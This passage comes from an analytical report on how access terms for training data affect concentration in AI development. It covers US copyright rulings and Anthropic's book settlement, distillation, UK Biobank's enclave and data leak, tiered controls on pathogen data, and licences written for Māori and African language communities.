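When no contract applies, copyright law sets the terms, and American courts have so far been fairly generous to developers. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He also ruled that scanning books the company had bought was fair use, because each digital file replaced a printed copy, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

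In effect, an American developer may train on any book for the price of a used copy and a scan, but it cannot assume that it may share the scans. Alsup's reasoning depended partly on the fact that Anthropic did not distribute its files, so a group of start-ups could not rely on his ruling if they bought one set of books and split the cost. Each would have to buy and scan its own. For an incumbent, $25 million is a minor expense, but for several small companies the duplicated cost could determine whether they can compete.

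Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on narrower grounds, because the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing text.

Anthropic settled over the pirated copies before a trial could set the damages. It complained of "inordinate pressure" because the damages might have been so large (Fortune, 2025). Under the terms, Anthropic pays at least $1.5 billion, or $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works (Ropes & Gray, 2025). The authors give up claims only for what the company did before 25 August 2025, and it gets no licence for the future.

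The settlement received final approval in July 2026. The *Order on Final Approval* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the administrator traced the owners through writers' associations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases. Finding the owners of half a million books is evidently possible, but it took a $1.5 billion fund to make the search worthwhile. A non-profit that wanted to license the same books for a shared corpus would first have to do a similar search.

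Anthropic also benefited from timing. It took the books when it had no product, and agreed to pay for them when its revenue exceeded $1 billion a year. A start-up that did the same now would risk a claim of similar size per book long before it had any revenue. The settlement therefore discourages newcomers from using a method that helped an existing leader, though it punished that leader too.

The law is still unsettled. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court upheld the finding that ROSS Intelligence's copying from the legal research service Westlaw was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), from The Rio Times, notes that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The ruling does not bind courts in California, where Anthropic and Meta won. The ruling is most worrying for developers that train on a company's database to compete with it, as specialised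 start-ups often want to do.

### Oxford's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI has obtained some library books by paying for new scans. According to Fortune (2025), it gave $50 million to a group of research institutions in 2025. The group includes Oxford University, whose Bodleian Libraries hold about 14 million printed items. Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* announced a pilot project to digitise public-domain material.

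The announcement did not explicitly mention training. *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (The News International, 2026) relays a *Guardian* report that OpenAI had added the scans to its training data. Oxford denied hiding this. It said that the material was modest in scale and out of copyright and that OpenAI's use was not exclusive, and it promised to begin publishing the scans openly within a few months.

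The amount of text is probably tiny compared with a training corpus. Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* mentions about 125,000 images of nineteenth- and twentieth-century doctoral theses, 429,000 catalogue-card files, and thousands of books from a storage site. At 600 tokens a page, the theses would contain about 75 million tokens. If there are 5,000 books and they are as long as Harvard's, they would add 1.2 billion. Together, the theses and books would make up about 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

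The terms matter more than the volume. Google's contracts delay commercial competitors by 15 years, while Oxford's arrangement should delay them only until the library publishes, perhaps a year or two after scanning. OpenAI still paid for the work, so attracting a sponsor does not always require exclusivity. But the pilot is weak evidence about a programme of Google's scale, because it was small and OpenAI also gained a research partner and some goodwill. COMMUNIA warns that a new wave of partnerships with non-EU companies could strengthen them further, and Oxford's terms offer libraries a way to limit that effect.

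### Data compared with the cost of compute

Marciniak names the capital needed for compute as the most immediate source of concentration. More compute allows better models, which attract customers whose payments fund more compute. The argument comes from a review of other research, without new measurements, but current spending makes it plausible. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

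Some of that money pays for warehouses and for serving customers, so the total overstates the cost of training. Even so, Anthropic's settlement, one of the largest known payments connected with training data, equals about four days of Meta's planned spending, and the cost of the scanning programme equals a few hours. An entrant that received every book in the world for free would still face nearly all of the cost of competing at the frontier.

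Counts of notable models by country show that the leading developers are in few countries but not why, although they are sometimes cited as evidence that data rules matter. Castro attributes 40 notable models to American organisations, 15 to Chinese ones and three to the EU, and suggests that access to training data may be among the reasons. Castro dates these figures to 2025, but they match the Stanford survey's count for 2024. The same survey credited the EU with 21 models for 2023. The EU's privacy and copyright rules were already in force then, so they cannot easily explain the fall. Europe also has less investment and compute, and the Stanford list is hand-picked.

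Google had its scanned books and the largest search engine, but this exclusive data did not give it a lasting lead. Anthropic started with neither and now competes with Google at the frontier. Anthropic had pirated millions of books, however, so its success does not show that a developer can compete without them. The leading developers all have huge numbers of processors, while their private data differs greatly, which suggests that compute is the more necessary of the two. This evidence is partly circular, because investors fund processors for companies whose models are already good.

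### How followers keep up

Developers of open-weight models are close behind the leaders. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in early 2026, so private data is unlikely to give the leaders a decisive advantage. However, the best open-weight developers are well funded. Alibaba, for example, runs large online businesses of its own. The four-month figure is therefore weak evidence of how far behind start-ups are. Models trained only on published data are further behind, but their developers usually have less compute as well, which may explain part of the gap.

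Some trailing developers make up for missing data by distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about a tenth of a percent of a 14-trillion-token corpus. That is far too little to replace pretraining text, but it could help considerably in the later stage of training.

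Distillation therefore works around some access terms better than others. If a company buys a private collection of worked mathematics problems, competitors may gain much of the resulting skill by training on its model's answers. They will find it harder to extract the contents of a million obscure books, because they would have to know what to ask, and the model retains only part of its training text. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to train on Claude's output, but enforcement depends on spotting the accounts that do so. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build a better model.

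The short lag has two possible explanations. Private data may add little to what anyone can crawl, in which case a shared dataset would change little under any terms. Or private data may add a lot, but followers may have obtained close substitutes through scraping, piracy and distillation. A lawful shared dataset would then mainly help developers that obey the rules, such as universities, public projects like Apertus and companies that cannot risk a lawsuit.

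One existing figure would help to choose between these explanations. Ben Zhao, an expert witness for the authors who sued Anthropic, compared the benefit of training on books with the benefit of using more compute to reach the same result, but in January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California kept the figure sealed.

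## Data gated for privacy, safety or community control, and whether the terms hold

Health charities, laboratories and language communities often restrict data for reasons other than competition, such as protecting patients, preventing misuse or keeping control of recordings of their own language. Their rules still affect who can build AI models. Some of these restrictions have been in place for years, so we can see what users do once they have the data, which is not yet possible for most of the library proposals. The evidence mainly concerns the first step, from access terms to who gets the data.

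### How UK Biobank admits researchers

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers. According to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*, researchers from universities, charities, governments and companies anywhere in the world may apply to use the data, but only for health research in the public interest. This restriction would probably rule out training a general model.

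The charity UK Biobank reviews each application, and the applicant's institution signs a contract to keep the data secure. Approved researchers then work on the Research Analysis Platform, a secure enclave in the cloud. Under UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions*, they may download summaries such as totals and graphs, but they need an exemption to download data about individuals.

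The access fee depends on the data, as UK Biobank sets out.

| Data | First three years | Each further year |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, physical measurements and health records | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| The above, plus blood tests and genetic markers | £6,000 | £2,000 |
| The above, plus scans and whole genomes | £9,000 | £3,000 |

Students and researchers in lower-income countries pay £500 for the first three years. Otherwise a start-up pays the same as a drug company, but even the highest fee is a small part of one researcher's salary.

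Users also pay for computing on the platform. New projects received a £1,000 credit until the summer of 2026. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 chip, that would buy roughly 650 hours, or about 10²¹ FLOP, though the platform's prices may be higher. That would be far too little to train a competitive general model, but medical models can be tiny, so a small team that gets the data can do leading work in this field. Delphi-2M, which European researchers described in *Nature* in 2025, forecasts more than 1,000 diseases with about 2 million parameters. Its developers trained it on the records of about 400,000 Biobank participants.

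Devex's *World's most comprehensive health database opens to LMIC researchers* reports that the database has more than 30,000 users in over 90 countries, with the most in the UK, the United States and China. Researchers can work from their own offices, so distance should not deter them as it deterred economists from using the Census Bureau's enclaves.

It is much less clear how many of them train AI models. medConfidential's *Consolidated biobank questions* (2026) mentions one applicant that describes itself as a "pure AI driven research lab". medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, complains that the charity does not publish whether a project received data in an enclave or got access to genetic samples. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell whether start-ups or large companies benefit more.

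### Models that may not leave the enclave

A trained model can reproduce parts of its training data, so some organisations that hold health data also restrict what researchers do with their models. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers, subject to approval, to bring a model into its enclave and train it there, but not to take a trained model out. UK LLC, which links health records to long-running population studies, forbids both bringing models in and taking trained models out. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires a trained model's outputs to follow the charity's rules on minimum numbers, which prevent published results from describing very small groups of people.

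Under an export ban, a start-up can show that its method works but can't sell the resulting model. A large company may be able to train a similar model on data from its own hospital partners. UK LLC's import ban also prevents researchers from adapting an open-weight model, which is usually the cheapest way for a small team to get a good model. Even FlexOlmo's method, in which owners keep their data and hand over trained modules, would break Genomics England's rule, because the modules are parts of a trained model.

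### The data that left UK Biobank

In April 2026, sellers on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites offered UK Biobank data in three listings, at least one of which appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data contained no names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale* quotes the technology minister, Ian Murray, who told Parliament that an accredited organisation had made a "legitimate download" of the data. UK Biobank, the charity that holds the data, calls both the download and the attempted sale clear breaches of its policy. On either account, the users had permission to work with the data and could download it without hacking the platform, so the ban on downloading individual records depended on users obeying it.

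Until late 2024, the charity let approved researchers download the data to their own systems. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described this as a structural weakness "built on trust". The charity moved to an enclave to gain more control, but an enclave offers limited protection if nobody checks what leaves it.

UK Biobank banned the individuals and institutions responsible and, at the government's request, closed the platform to everyone else. The closure shut out more than 20,000 researchers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. The charity planned to start readmitting them in September. On 22 October its chief executive, Rory Collins, said that an independent security company had judged the platform safe, but the charity was still waiting for official approval (Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026)). The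 University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

Work will still be slower after that. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) says that researchers will at first be unable to download even their results. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automatic system will follow by early 2027. To get access, researchers and institutions must have completed their training, sent in their annual reports and deleted data from finished projects. Collins extended every project by six months to make up for the closure.

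The closure affected researchers unequally. When the charity moved to the platform, it let people who had already downloaded data keep using their copies until their projects ended. Some could presumably carry on in 2026, while those who had only used the platform had to stop. The charity accepted no new applications while the platform was closed. Developers that crawled the web before sites began to opt out have an advantage similar to that of the researchers who kept copies.

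The charity now wants to remove as many of the old copies as possible. Its contract lets it audit whether researchers have deleted them, and it plans to focus on the riskiest cases. An audit can find a forgotten folder on a university server but is unlikely to find a deliberately hidden copy.

### Tiers for biological data that could be misused

Some scientists want to restrict a small part of biological data because AI models trained on it might help someone cause a pandemic. In 2025 more than 100 researchers supported controls on such data after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues developed the idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026).

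Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose the fullest version, with five access levels, in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At the second, the data holder would control access and log who used the data. At the third, users would have to prove their identity. At the two highest, they would work in a secure enclave, with approval for each use or screening in advance. The rules would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

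Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this kind of data is a good point of control because it is costly to produce and needs expertise, whereas computing power and code are widely available. They also have some evidence that the data matters. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain virus data, and both models did worse on related tasks. When some of the paper's authors trained Evo 2 further on data of the kind its developers had omitted, it improved. Excluding data therefore offers little protection if others can find it and add it to an open model.

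Developers currently have to decide for themselves which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium, argues in a 2026 memo that a federal system of managed access would make it safe to open more data. Supporters of gated library collections make the same argument about books still in copyright.

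The main objection to gated access, as it affects concentration, is that established institutions cope with it best. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) raises the concern that academic laboratories would struggle to sustain managed access. Past experience supports this concern. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees controlling access to genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. Some researchers find the decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. A start-up may run out of money while waiting for a decision, whereas a large institute can work on something else.

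An enclave for training AI models also needs a great deal of computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this would be expensive and might require partnerships with the largest cloud companies, several of which build AI models themselves. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of its running costs. Without that funding, the two highest levels would probably be open only to wealthy institutions.

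A company that produces its own data would have a further advantage. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that privately funded researchers do not have to submit data to national repositories. Bloomfield and colleagues would also apply the security rules to private laboratories. But a company could still train on its own data, while its competitors would have to apply to use somebody else's.

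The proposal would protect smaller users in several ways. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. An independent board would write clear rules so that similar applicants got similar answers. The most important protection is the narrow scope, because a developer that needs only unrestricted data would never have to apply for access. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says it is unresolved whether controls can be limited to data on human pathogens or must be broader. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels will need revision if models can learn the same abilities from unrestricted data.

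Access controls can also slow urgent work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have applied in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials recognise the outbreak, but some of the most valuable research may come before they do.

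These controls aim to prevent wide access to dangerous abilities, so some concentration is intended. They are better judged by whether legitimate research groups of every size can get access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, applies this standard by calling for transparent and consistent criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. The reasons for restricting a small set of pathogen data do not justify restricting unrelated data such as old novels.

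### Licences written for language communities

Some communities fear that outside companies will take recordings of their language and sell products back to them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected 310 hours of speech from about 2,500 people in ten days, according to *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. It shares data under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Users need permission, and they must respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people.

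The Nwulite Obodo licence, developed at the University of Pretoria for African language data, sets terms by the user's location. Users in Africa and other developing countries get terms close to an ordinary open licence. Users elsewhere have to offer the community a benefit, in money or in kind.

This licence sets different terms for a start-up in Lagos and for Google, which most of the gated book collections do not. But location is an imperfect guide to need. Some African start-ups register in the United States to attract investors and might face the stricter terms, while a multinational might qualify for the looser ones through a local subsidiary.

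There is little public evidence of uptake of either licence. Te Hiku wrote its licence mainly for its own material, and it is unclear how many datasets use the Nwulite Obodo licence or whether any large developer has paid under it. The two licences therefore show more about the terms communities want than about the effects of those terms.

A community also cannot control recordings that others have put online. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, its 2022 speech-recognition model, lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio in the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its ten days. OpenAI gathered its audio from the web and identified the languages with software, so some of those hours may not be Māori. Te Hiku's careful transcripts were probably more useful per hour, but Te Hiku's licence could not stop a large company from building a model that handles Māori. OpenAI then published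 Whisper's parameters, which let anyone adapt the model without Te Hiku's permission.

### How licence terms get lost

Many datasets can be downloaded without anyone's approval, under a licence that users are expected to read. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and licence error rates exceeded 50%. The licence shown was often more permissive than the one the creator had chosen, so a developer could comply with it and still break the creator's terms.

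*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues, followed licences from datasets to models and then to applications. It covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by using a permissive licence.

Losses compound across steps. If we assume that terms are as likely to disappear between dataset and model as between model and application, they would survive both steps about 42% of the time. A duty to give improvements back would then reach fewer than half of the applications.

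These audits measure licence mismatches, which are not always legal violations. Courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on the data. The audits cover public projects, where anyone can compare the licences. Closed products might have fewer mismatches because companies have lawyers, or more because nobody outside can check.

### What a contract can enforce

The table uses Open Future's distinction between conditions a contract can handle and those it cannot, and also shows how an owner might discover a breach.

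| Condition | Can a contract handle it? | How the owner might find out about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes | Unregistered users cannot get the files from the owner |
| Stated purpose | Yes | A paper or product reveals another use |
| No commercial use | Yes | A company sells a product and someone traces it to the data |
| No passing on | Not reliably | Someone posts or advertises a copy |
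| Guaranteed revenue | Not reliably | The owner inspects the user's accounts |

Open Future's distinction holds best for registration, which the owner can check before sharing the data. Open Future is too optimistic about limits on purpose and commercial use once the files are on a user's own computers. A contract can forbid training a general model, but the owner may never learn that a developer has mixed the data with trillions of other tokens. UK Biobank discovered its breach because sellers advertised publicly, and it would have had much more trouble detecting a company that quietly trained a model on a downloaded copy.

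A contract also generally binds only those who sign it. If a user leaks scans of out-of-copyright books, the library can take action against that user but usually not against a stranger who finds the files. Copyright holders can also take action against people who never signed anything. Contract terms are therefore weakest for public-domain books, which most of the shared book collections offer first.

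An enclave can replace trust with technical control, but Open Future expects that it would serve only a few libraries. Checking outputs is also harder for AI than for statistics, because staff can read a table of averages but can't tell whether a model contains someone's medical record by reading its billions of parameters. The simplest safe rule is to keep the model inside the enclave, which removes most of its commercial value.

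### Who bears the cost of weak enforcement

Critics of gated access argue that weakly enforced terms burden only the people who follow them. UK Biobank's closure fits this argument well, since thousands of researchers lost months of work because of a few people's misconduct. Similarly, a university that respects a library's non-commercial terms gives up some uses of the data, while an anonymous web scraper takes the same pages without accepting any terms.

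Supporters of gated access reply that contracts do bind the developers that matter most for concentration. Large companies are easy to find, can afford to pay damages and have reputations to protect. Courts can also make them hand over internal documents in lawsuits, as Anthropic had to do.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose, for example, that a licence for 100,000 books costs $1 million, and that a court would award $3,000 per book, or $300 million, against a developer that used them without a licence.

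| Developer | Chance of being caught | Most it could pay | Expected cost of ignoring the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 50% | $300 million | $150 million |
| Start-up worth $10 million | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |

The large company will buy the licence. The start-up saves money on average by ignoring the terms, because it is unlikely to be caught and cannot lose more than it has. A law-abiding start-up of the same size pays $1 million, a tenth of its value. The licence requirement therefore gets the large company to comply, but it also puts the start-up that complies at a disadvantage to the one that doesn't.

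Suppose instead that the licence is free for companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue. Both start-ups can then use the books lawfully, and the owner has to watch only a few large companies, which are the easiest to find and sue. Meta took a similar approach with its Llama licence, which required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Weak enforcement does less damage when the terms apply only to firms that are easy to find. The owner would still need a way to learn which data those firms had used.

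Developers of any size can also be visible because they are open. The Dutch language model GEITje was withdrawn after a copyright complaint, and its developers were exposed partly because they had been open about their training data. A company that keeps its data secret is safer until someone sues. Weakly enforced terms therefore penalise openness as well as honesty, and they most affect the non-profit and academic groups that shared datasets are often meant to help.

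Enforcement can also come too late to affect which firms lead in AI. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books did bind the company, but only after the books had helped it become large and visible.
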